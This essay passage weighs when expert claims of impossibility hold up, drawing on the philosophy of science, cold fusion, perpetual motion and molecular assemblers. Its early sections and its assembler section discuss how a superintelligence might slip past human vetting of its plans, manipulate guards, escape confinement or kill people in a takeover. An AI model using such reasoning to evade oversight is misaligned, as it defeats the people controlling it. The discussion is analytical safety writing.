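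People in the tenth century knew that evaporation cools things, and used it to keep water cool in porous jars. They didn't know that boiling points change with pressure, or that a vapour releases its heat when it condenses, which Joseph Black worked out in the eighteenth century. Without those facts, they would see in the drawing only a pump pushing the same fluid round a closed loop. An intelligent observer who noticed that squeezing the vapour makes it hot might even expect the machine to warm the house.

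The air conditioner is a method surprise, because people have always wanted cool houses. The tenth-century observer would recognise the result at once if somebody switched the machine on.

### Strong uncontainability

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so can't make precise predictions about what it can do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than the observer, because a less intelligent machine may surprise people by searching possibilities that they find hard to handle.

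Strong uncontainability adds a condition about knowledge. Let s be a complete description of a strategy, K what the observer knows, and F some further facts that the agent knows and the observer doesn't. The agent is strongly uncontainable in a domain if it has good strategies there for which:

P(s works | K) is low, but P(s works | K and F) is high

For the air conditioner, s is the drawing and F is the behaviour of boiling liquids under pressure. A beaten chess player isn't missing any facts of this kind. This difference limits how well people can control a machine by reading its plans and vetoing the dangerous ones. They can veto a plan they would never have thought of if they recognise it as dangerous, but they will miss a dangerous plan that looks pointless to them because they lack the relevant facts.

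Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI*, with a short proof, that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody can predict all its decisions exactly, which is a weaker claim than strong uncontainability. People often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced, so the proof does not support the stronger claim.

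Some domains are too small for any agent to be uncontainable. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could use its transistors as a radio to get onto the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

### Reasons for and against expecting it

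Yampolskiy reprints two arguments for expecting strong uncontainability and two against, all from Yudkowsky's notes on the idea. One argument in favour is that some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and many of the ways people have found to exploit it came as a surprise. The other argument is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and there is no obvious reason to assume that we are the first generation to have the true laws of the universe.

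But we know some domains very well. Yudkowsky's example is that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei and involve a few electronvolts per molecule, whereas removing one proton from a lead nucleus takes about eight million. This rules out every chemical recipe, including those nobody has thought of.

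The other argument against faster-than-light travel comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old universe. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, a small fraction of its age. If faster-than-light travel were possible, visitors could also have come from much more distant galaxies, and their absence would be harder to explain. Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so the absence of visitors is also some evidence about what superintelligences elsewhere have managed to do.

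The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, as Yudkowsky says. Suppose there is an even chance that no other civilisation ever arose. Then the probability of seeing no visitors is at least 50% if faster-than-light travel is possible and at most 100% if it is impossible, so the likelihood ratio against it is at most 2. The argument also applies only to powers whose effects would be visible across interstellar distances. A superintelligence orbiting another star could have found a new way to manipulate its makers without our seeing any sign of it.

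### The same induction in the philosophy of science

The question about the true laws of the universe closely parallels a debate among philosophers of science. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, since otherwise their success would be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) answered by listing twelve theories that were once successful but relied on things we no longer believe in. Those things include phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly made things hot.

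Laudan claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose objects we still think exist, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones whose objects we now reject. His best case is the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted that a round disc would cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, and experiment confirmed it. The pessimistic induction is the argument from such cases that, because most successful past theories were false, ours probably are too.

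Laudan estimated his ratio of six to one without counting cases. He introduced it with "I daresay" and had admitted earlier in the paper that a proper test would need an extensive search of the historical record.

Even a correct ratio would not settle Yudkowsky's question, because having a false theory is different from lacking a capability. The tenth-century householder had no false theory of refrigerants to give up. When Einstein dispensed with the ether in 1905, lenses and telegraphs worked as before. Anyone who infers unforeseen capabilities from past false theories also has to show that a new theory would let people do something they could not do before.

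Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, from his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, is closer to what Yudkowsky needs. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the accepted ones. Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes the argument as an induction from every field and period of science to the present and the future.

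Stanford blames this on human minds, which are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious alternatives, a phrase quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* If he is right, a better mind might find theories that we have overlooked, which is some support for the middle conclusion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that the overlooked theories will not be radically different from ours if each new theory keeps most of what the old one got right. For instance, Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, though physicists changed their minds about what the equations described.

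### Mizrahi's random samples

Moti Mizrahi accuses the pessimists of cherry-picking. In *The Pessimistic Induction* (2012), he tried to replace Laudan's list with a random sample. He searched for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of science, found 124 instances, and drew 40 with a random number generator. Scientists still accepted 29 of these theories, had abandoned six (15%) and were debating five. Even if the debated theories count as false, the total is 27.5%, well short of the majority that the pessimistic induction requires.

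The philosopher Brad Wray called this work preliminary, and Mizrahi responded with a larger search, reported in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. This time he searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", and sampled 40 of 1,046 entries. He classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and three as abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

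Two of those classifications look wrong. Epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually, defeated the rival view that they exist in miniature from the start. Mizrahi also listed jumping genes as debated, though biologists have accepted them for decades. Correcting both would help his case. A sample of 40 is small, but it would be very unlikely to include only three abandoned theories if most theories had been abandoned.

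The problem is Mizrahi's choice of sources. A blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), points out that three of the four books in the first study describe present-day science, where discarded theories are much less likely to appear. It adds that recent theories have had less time to meet contrary evidence, and that some of the sampled theories are probably not fundamental, though the debate is usually about fundamental ones. Mizrahi notes in the later paper that the dictionaries do have entries on caloric and phlogiston, but those are famous failures, and the dictionaries still leave out most of the forgotten ones.

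His other comparisons are weaker. He took 50 search results for "posit" from life-science articles published since 1982, found 32 things that scientists still believe in, and compared them with the twelve on Laudan's list. But Laudan said there were many more examples than his twelve, and articles published since 1982 naturally discuss what scientists believe now.

A fairer test would be to take everything scientists accepted at one date and check how much of it survived. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 table of simple substances allows a small test of this kind. Of its 33 entries, 23 are still considered chemical elements. Five others, such as lime and magnesia, turned out to be compounds, and three were elements that nobody had yet isolated. The remaining two are light and caloric, the substance heat was thought to be made of. One table cannot represent all of science, but this one shows that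 a field can be right about most details and still badly wrong about something as basic as heat.

Ludwig Fahrbach defends current science by pointing to how much of all scientific work is recent. He estimates that scientific output doubles every 15 to 20 years, and that the discarded theories Laudan lists all come from the first 5% of scientific work ever done. He thinks it would be hard to find even one or two comparably successful theories that scientists have accepted and then abandoned in the past 50 to 80 years. Wray replies that someone in 1950 could have made the same argument about the theories of the previous sixty years, and that it would have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that scientists at different dates are not equally justified in making such a claim. For example, general relativity has passed tests that Aristotle's theory of crystalline spheres never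 faced.

Peter Lewis found a separate flaw in the pessimistic induction. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and that all the true ones succeed, along with 5% of the 980 false ones. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed, so only 29% of the successful theories are true. Success is still a good test of truth, since 95% of the false theories fail it. If half of the 1,000 theories were true, the same test would make 95% of the successful ones true. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore mean only that true theories used to be rare.

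These points count against treating all present theories alike, though they don't show that those theories are final. Magnus (2009) defends Stanford's argument but expects it to justify doubt about some theories and not others, and *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* distinguishes inductions over the whole of science from inductions within one field. Yudkowsky's question about the true laws of the universe might have a different answer for the physics of ordinary matter than for the study of persuasion.

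### Carroll's argument that everyday physics is complete

The physicist Sean Carroll has argued since 2010 that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. He means the laws for ordinary matter at the temperatures and pressures people encounter, and excludes the early universe, the inside of black holes and the nature of dark matter. Everyday objects are made of electrons, protons and neutrons, and the protons and neutrons are made of quarks. Gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces act on these particles, and the equations describing the particles and forces have passed every test under everyday conditions.

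Carroll uses a feature of quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, to rule out laws nobody has thought of. If an unknown particle could push on an electron, the same interaction would let physicists create that particle by colliding electrons with their antiparticles. Chemical bonds involve a few electronvolts, and accelerators reach trillions of electronvolts. Physicists should therefore have already found any particle that interacts with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect daily life. Any undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to make a difference. Physicists have also looked for new forces by measuring tiny twists in suspended weights, and they would have detected a force as strong as gravity at any range longer than about a twentieth of a millimetre.

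Physicists have been overconfident before about how complete their knowledge was. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established, and within two years Röntgen had found X-rays and Becquerel had found radioactivity. But physicists at the time could not explain why the sun had shone for so long, why atoms emit light of particular colours or what holds molecules together. These were gaps in the physics of familiar things, whereas the gaps Carroll acknowledges are in remote or extreme conditions.

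His argument depends on quantum field theory being right in the range where physicists have tested it. If it is, surprises in earlier centuries don't give us reason to expect new ones in the basic laws of everyday matter, because people in the tenth century had nothing like a tested theory with known limits. A computer in a sealed room would then be very unlikely to reach the outside through an undiscovered force, though it might still do so through ordinary radio waves.

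### New surprises from known laws

A surprise like the air conditioner doesn't require a new law of nature, because the missing facts, F, can also be about what a particular arrangement of matter does. In 1985, no known material was a superconductor, carrying electricity without resistance, above 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). A physicist shown a recipe for baking yttrium, barium and copper oxides into a black ceramic that would superconduct at 90 kelvin could have understood every step and still thought it very unlikely to work. Experimenters made that ceramic in 1987, and physicists still disagree about why it superconducts. The recipe meets the definition of a strategy the observer would not recognise, although the electrons in the ceramic obey laws that physicists had known for half a century.

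Today's physics leaves room for surprises because nobody can work out all the consequences of known laws. An exact description of 300 particles, each with only two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which can miss an arrangement that behaves strangely.

Known physical laws still limit what such a surprise can achieve. When it is 35 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the second law of thermodynamics allows a cooling machine to move at most about 20 units of heat for each unit of electricity. This limit is the indoor temperature measured from absolute zero (293 degrees) divided by the difference between the two temperatures (15 degrees). Good household units move three to five. An engineer shown an air conditioner from a thousand years in the future might not understand any of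 its parts, but could be confident that it would not exceed this limit, which the tenth-century householder had no way to work out. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, recommends using physics to set limits in this way, and thinks we can at least exclude some possibilities for a world with dominant AI.

Limits on energy do little to narrow what is possible in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. All of them would obey the physics Carroll describes, but nobody can tell from that physics which would cure a disease or cause one. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported an odd repeating sequence in the DNA of a gut bacterium and wrote that they did not know its function. Biologists later found that it was part of a bacterial defence against viruses, called CRISPR, which they adapted in 2012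 into a cheap and precise way to edit genes. Biologists already wanted to edit genes, so CRISPR was another method surprise.

Human psychology lacks even a reliable theory from which to calculate. In December 1997 a Japanese television cartoon showed red and blue frames alternating about twelve times a second, and 685 viewers, most of them children, went to hospital, many with seizures. A reviewer who knew nothing about photosensitive epilepsy could have read the whole script and seen no danger. But neurologists did know about the condition, and the scene harmed only a tiny fraction of the millions watching. The incident is evidence that minds have weaknesses a layperson would not guess, but much weaker evidence that a machine could find one in whichever guard it faced.

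Owners can reduce that risk by restricting what a machine can say. If it can only answer yes or no to a question they chose, they can think through both replies in advance. A page of 2,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, allows about 10²⁸⁶³ different messages. Most are gibberish, but nobody could check the rest for one that influences a reader in a way psychologists have not discovered. A machine restricted to yes or no would be far less useful, because it could never tell its owners anything they had not thought to ask about.

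## Ideas that experts rejected and that have not worked

Lists of mistaken denials leave out the cases where experts called something impossible and were right. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans quotes Carl Sagan's reminder that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Perpetual motion, cold fusion, the Bell Rocket Belt and the molecular assembler have all failed so far, for different reasons.

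### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would keep doing work, such as raising water or grinding corn, without using up any source of energy. People have proposed such machines since at least the twelfth century. A common design is a wheel with hinged weights around its rim. The weights swing outwards on one side, where they have more leverage, and fold in on the other, which is meant to keep the wheel turning. The design fails because at any moment there are more weights on the folded side, which cancels the extra leverage. Over a full turn each weight rises exactly as far as it falls, so no energy is left over to do work.

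In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, and complained that the search had ruined many families. The Academy could rely on the laws of mechanics and a long record of failures, but there was no general law of energy until the 1840s. In that decade James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in water, and found that the same amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. Physicists concluded that energy changes form but the total stays the same, so they no longer needed to find the flaw in each new design to reject it.

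Some inventors have still had their machines tested. In the 1980s the American inventor Joseph Newman sued the US Patent Office for refusing to patent a motor that he said produced more energy than it took in. The National Bureau of Standards tested the motor in 1986 and found that it produced less energy than it took in during every test.

Conservation of energy has also survived doubts among physicists. Around 1930, beta decay, in which a nucleus throws out an electron, puzzled them because the electron usually carried less energy than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the law in such cases. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy, and Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected it in 1956. But someone who relies on the law can still be wrong about what is possible if they don't know about a store of energy, as Clarke's imaginary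 scientist of 1890 was about the bomb.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed electricity through heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the electricity and any known chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

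Physicists objected that nuclei repel each other. To fuse, two deuterium nuclei must get over or tunnel through an electrical barrier that Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, put at hundreds of kiloelectronvolts (keV). At room temperature a nucleus has about 0.00004 keV. If two bare nuclei approach each other with an energy of E keV, their chance of tunnelling through is roughly:

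e^(−31.4/√E)

At 10 keV, a typical energy in a fusion reactor, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. At 1 keV it is about 1 in 40 trillion, and at room temperature it is effectively zero. Electrons raise the chance by partly shielding the nuclei from each other. In 1989 Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated the fusion rate in a deuterium molecule, including this shielding. At that rate, deuterium with the mass of the sun would produce a few fusions a year.

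The other objection was that the neutrons Fleischmann and Pons reported were many millions of times too few. One watt of fusion power takes about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, and roughly half of them should release a neutron. The experimenters survived, though that much radiation would kill anyone working beside the cell within hours.

Most scientists quickly rejected the claim. Less than six weeks after the announcement, Koonin and his Caltech colleague Nathan Lewis attacked it at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Lewis argued that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the heat measurements, that the cell could have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that there were too few control experiments. A group at MIT ran a matched pair of cells for ten days, looking for extra heat, neutrons, gamma rays, helium and tritium (a heavier form of hydrogen that fusion produces),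 and found none. In November a US Department of Energy panel advised against any special funding.

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that cold fusion was dismissed too quickly. They acknowledge that some of them work in the field. They point to results from 1993, when American and Japanese groups reported excess heat almost every time the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and never below that ratio. They also rely on the philosopher Heather Douglas's principle that people should take more care to avoid errors with worse consequences. Wrongly dismissing cold fusion could deprive the world of a source of cheap, clean energy, so they would require little evidence to justify further research. Like Ord's wager, this reasoning can justify spending some money on a doubtful idea, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true.

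Edward Teller cited past surprises in defense of cold fusion. Messinger and colleagues recount that at a workshop in October 1989, he said the history of science was full of things that had happened after somebody predicted they were impossible. He recalled a joke by the physicist Ernest Lawrence: "When Teller says it is impossible, he is frequently wrong." Teller thought success was unlikely, but he wanted the research to continue as pure science and considered it much too early to talk about applications.

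Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) describes a later, more careful test that Google paid for. Starting in 2015, about thirty researchers worked on it with $10 million, and they kept it quiet until they published in *Nature* in 2019. Some tried to pack extra hydrogen into palladium, which normally takes up about 0.7 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. By then advocates put the threshold for fusion at 0.875, and the researchers passed it only twice in several dozen tests. Others heated 420 samples of nickel powder to check Italian claims of excess heat and found none, using equipment that could detect a gain of about 10%. Thomas Schenkel's group at Berkeley drove deuterium into palladium with pulses of electricity for weeks at a time, as a Los Alamos team had done in the 1990s, but did not see the extra tritium that team had reported.

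The nickel and tritium results are clear evidence against those claims. The palladium work is less conclusive because the researchers rarely reached the conditions in which the effect is supposed to appear. They said that cold fusion might still be real.

Members of the Google group went on to study a kind of fusion that nobody disputes, in which a beam of ions starts the reaction. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that Curtis Berlinguette's group in Vancouver fired deuterium ions into one side of a palladium foil and used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium in from the other side. Switching on the cell raised the number of fusions by 15%. According to Nature Asia (2025), the device produces about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

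In July 2026 Schenkel, Jeremy Munday and their colleagues reported that fusion in palladium and titanium foils became rarer as they lowered the energy of their beam, as expected, but that the rate levelled off below about 2 keV. Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026) gives the rate in some samples as roughly 10¹⁸ times the rate predicted for bare nuclei. The ratio is so large mainly because the predicted rate is so small. In Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, Munday says the output is still far too small for energy production.

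The team suspects that electrons and defects in the metal shield the nuclei from each other unusually well. Konrad Czerski, whose group in Europe had already seen a similar plateau, thinks instead that some of the deuterium is fusing at ordinary thermal energies. If he is right, such fusion, which physicists dismissed in 1989, does happen in metals, but much too rarely to warm a jar of water. After 37 years, there is still no experiment that other laboratories can repeat to produce the heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported.

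Some kinds of fusion can happen without great heat. George Musser, in Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026), describes a thriving field of research on exotic atoms that "won't solve the energy crisis". A muon is a particle like an electron but 207 times as heavy. If it replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, it pulls the nuclei about 200 times closer together, and they can fuse even in liquid hydrogen. Luis Alvarez's group observed this in 1956. One muon can set off about 150 fusions of deuterium with tritium. Each fusion releases 17.6 million electronvolts, for a total of 2,640 million, but making the muon takes at least 5,000 million.

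### The Bell Rocket Belt

The Rocket Belt was a backpack with two nozzles that Bell built for the US Army and first flew in 1961. The Army lost interest because the belt could fly for only 21 seconds. Evans compares it with the Wright Flyer, since both were expensive and impractical and looked like toys. But Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wrights' first flights, while the Rocket Belt never improved much. Evans insists that this judgment isn't hindsight, and that "we knew it in 1962".

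His reason is that the belt would need more fuel than anyone could carry. It burned almost a litre a second, so half an hour in the air would take almost 1,800 litres. Evans puts the weight of that fuel at almost two tonnes. The fuel was concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which is about 1.4 times as dense as water, so by this calculation the true figure is nearer two and a half tonnes.

Even that is far too low, because the belt would have to hold up the fuel as well as the pilot. A hovering rocket burns fuel in proportion to its total weight at that moment, which gives:

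starting mass = final mass × e^(gt/v)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), t is the time in the air and v is the speed of the exhaust, about 1,200 metres per second for hydrogen peroxide. The pilot and the empty belt together weighed roughly 115 kilograms. For a 21-second flight the multiplier is 1.19, so the belt needs about 22 kilograms of fuel. For a half-hour flight the multiplier is about 2.4 million, so the starting mass is more than 200,000 tonnes, even if the tanks weigh nothing. Hydrogen and oxygen, among the best rocket fuels, would cut the starting mass to about 15 tonnes.

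The Flyer did not face this problem, because its wings held it up. Its propellers had to produce thrust equal to only about a sixth of its weight, and a better engine or a more streamlined shape would let it fly further. The equation for the Rocket Belt applies to any rocket that holds a person up by thrust alone, but not to a jet engine, which draws its oxygen and most of the gas it expels from the air. Bell tried a small jet engine in 1969, and people now fly turbine-powered suits for several minutes at a time.

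Evans concludes that "that looks like a toy" and "people always say that" are equally useless as forecasts, and that a forecast needs a theory of why the technology will or won't improve. He admits that such theories can mislead. Hiram Maxim, who built a huge steam-powered flying machine in the 1890s, thought he had solved everything except the engine, and the petrol engine later arrived.

Evans gave driverless cars as an example of a technology that might be stuck, because the last 10% of the problem could need 90% of the effort and perhaps a different approach. That example is now out of date. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Evans based his doubt about cars on an impression of how hard the remaining work was, whereas he based his case against the Rocket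 Belt on a calculation.

### Molecular assemblers

The dispute over molecular assemblers is unsettled, and it matters for superintelligence because some arguments about AI risk rely on these machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by pressing reactive molecules into place one at a time, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide at random. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could use such machines to make tiny replicators that would spread through the air and poison almost everyone at the same moment.

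The idea depends on assemblers copying themselves. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. If it and its copies kept copying themselves, thirty doublings would produce about a billion assemblers, which could do the job in a week.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms within about a nanometre of each other. He thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

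Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, leaving the other atoms to react as they do in ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, already work without gripping every atom. In a 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that ribosomes and enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments.

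The most direct attempt to build an assembler was a collaboration led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, which hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Nearly all its work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded easily to the surface but usually came away with the tool when it was withdrawn. A tip containing germanium left the atoms behind in one simulation out of five, and a silicon tip never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time. The original study also found that two of the tools would fuse if they met tip to tip.

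Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had started out as a critic of Drexler's ideas, led the collaboration's only experimental team. From 2008 the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon and did much better, but by the early 2010s the wider project had faded. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure from single atoms, 33 years after researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. Enthusiasts had expected much faster progress. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

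Yudkowsky and Soares answer the sceptics with existence proofs from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Like other cells, they contain ribosomes, which follow coded instructions to make almost any protein. Some proteins make materials that are not protein, such as the minerals in bone and the lignin in wood.

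These examples show that self-copying, programmable machines on this scale are possible. They also show that Smalley's "fat fingers" objection doesn't hold in general. However, ribosomes work in water and string together a small set of ready-made parts, and no organism builds diamond atom by atom. Algae therefore don't show that a machine can place atoms freely in a dry, rigid structure, or that it can copy itself every hour, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect Drexler's replicators to do.

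If Anyone Builds It argues that evolution stopped well short of what physics allows. Evolution can change a design only by small steps that each help. Proteins suit that process because weak forces hold them in shape, so a small change often leaves them working. An engineer could use stronger bonds. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond-like pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. This argument avoids LeConte's mistake of treating the limits of birds as limits on flying machines, and it is a good reason to think that better machines than cells are possible. But as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, we can calculate how well a finished device would perform without knowing how to make it.

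Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could probably work out how to build assemblers, because they expect the problem to take mostly thinking and only brief testing. Sceptics reply that somebody would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Moriarty's ten months support the sceptics, since the simulations had not revealed his problem with the microscope tip. But a cleverer planner might have started with silicon, and a million copies of a fast machine could plan many experiments at once. Yudkowsky and Soares also say their case does not need assemblers, and the takeover story in their book deliberately avoids them. Engineered germs, for instance, would need only the kind of machinery that algae and ribosomes already show is possible.

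### What makes a denial reliable

Experts' reasons for rejecting an idea are a better guide to whether the rejection will hold up than their eminence. The most reliable reason is that the idea violates a general law, because the law also rules out designs that nobody has thought of yet. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out future perpetual motion machines as well as past ones. When experts who cite such a law are wrong, it is usually because they have applied it to something it does not forbid, such as drawing on an undiscovered source of energy.

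A quantified obstacle can be nearly as good, depending on which designs it covers and how large the gap is. Newcomb's square-cube argument covered too few designs. The Rocket Belt's fuel equation covers every rocket of that kind, so better valves or tanks could not have overcome the obstacle. For cold fusion, the gap was so wide that even fusion rates in metal 10¹⁸ times higher than expected still haven't produced useful power. The calculated margin against a bomb igniting the atmosphere was much narrower, but the calculation used deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

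The weakest reason for denying that something can be done is that nobody knows how to do it. Wilbur Wright had no better reason for doubting human flight in 1901, and what remains of Smalley's case against assemblers rests mostly on this reason, since he never showed by calculation that dry assembly must fail. A single new idea can overturn such a denial, but the denial can also hold for a long time, as it has for assemblers in the forty years since Drexler proposed them.

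We can't tell from stories about past mistakes whether a denial rests on a physical law or only on failed attempts. Someone planning defences against a superintelligence can safely assume that it will not get energy from nothing. It would be much riskier to assume that it could never build an assembler only because people have tried and failed.

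## How the examples were chosen, and what fuller records show

People often hear an expert's verdict without the reasons behind it. It then helps to know how often experts' denials turn out wrong. We can't estimate that from the examples of Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright, because they weren't chosen at random.

### Searching for failures and drawing at random

Michael Aird raises this problem in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, after questioning the individual cases. He guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky searched for forecasts that supported their point, remembered some from earlier searches of that kind, or knew of many forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has also written about the dangers of AI, uses the same four cases. Aird suspects that the three men influenced one another or share a source. If so, their agreement adds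 no evidence, because all three are using the same sample.

Aird makes the statistical argument in a footnote, comparing the hypothesis that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time with the hypothesis that they are right 1% of the time. Someone looking for blunders is almost as likely to find four good examples under the first hypothesis as under the second, so finding them hardly helps to choose between the two.

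To see how much the method of choosing examples matters, suppose experts have issued 1,000 denials, and either 1% or 30% of them were wrong. At 1%, there should be about ten failures, and the chance that there are at least four to find is about 99%. At 30%, there should be about 300, and finding four is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01, so a listener who began at even odds between the two hypotheses should stay close to even odds.

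Now suppose that someone draws four denials at random from the 1,000 and all four turn out to have been wrong. The probabilities are:

0.3⁴ = 0.0081 if 30% of denials are wrong

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001 if 1% of denials are wrong

The ratio is 810,000, so the listener should be almost certain that the error rate is not 1%. The four stories could be identical in both versions.

A ratio near 1 depends on a thorough search. If the searcher notices only one failure in ten, a 1% error rate gives one noticed failure on average, and the chance of finding four or more falls to about 2%. Finding four would then favour the 30% hypothesis by about 50 to 1. But people have long collected failed denials, and Luke Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* alone links to six lists of them.

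Aird also wonders whether all three authors' use of such murky cases is weak evidence that clear ones are scarce, though he says he has not searched for any. The history of flight is evidence against this, because Newcomb's article of October 1903 is authentic, confident and wrong. It is a much better example than Wilbur Wright's remark to his brother.

### What a few picked cases can still teach

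Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped with a study of technological trends at the research group AI Impacts, replied that hand-picked cases are still informative if they come from a small pool. Suppose there have been only 100 important technologies, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. Then at least 2% of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise, no matter how someone picked those two examples.

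For Ord's purposes 2% is already uncomfortably high, since he is asking people not to bet their lives on a denial. However, the pool contains only technologies that arrived, and someone who hears a denial doesn't yet know whether the technology will arrive. If experts also denied 900 others that never came, the known failures would be 2 in 902 denials, or about 0.2%. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore a minimum for how often an important technology surprises people, but the minimum it sets for how often a denial is wrong is much lower.

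Another reader defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea how heavy a gram is learns a great deal from the weight of one jelly baby, because it rules out most of what they might have believed. Aird agreed, but answered that how examples are chosen matters more than how many there are. If a shopkeeper picks out the heaviest jelly baby in the packet, the customer learns how heavy they get but little about the average. Similarly, a hand-picked failure can show how badly an expert can be wrong, even if it can't show how often experts are wrong.

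That is enough to show that an expert's denial is not a guarantee. Aird agrees, and suspects that many people do start out believing that experts are almost certainly right. His argument therefore doesn't challenge the modest conclusion that such denials can be wrong, but it weakens the stronger claim in Clarke's first law that they usually are.

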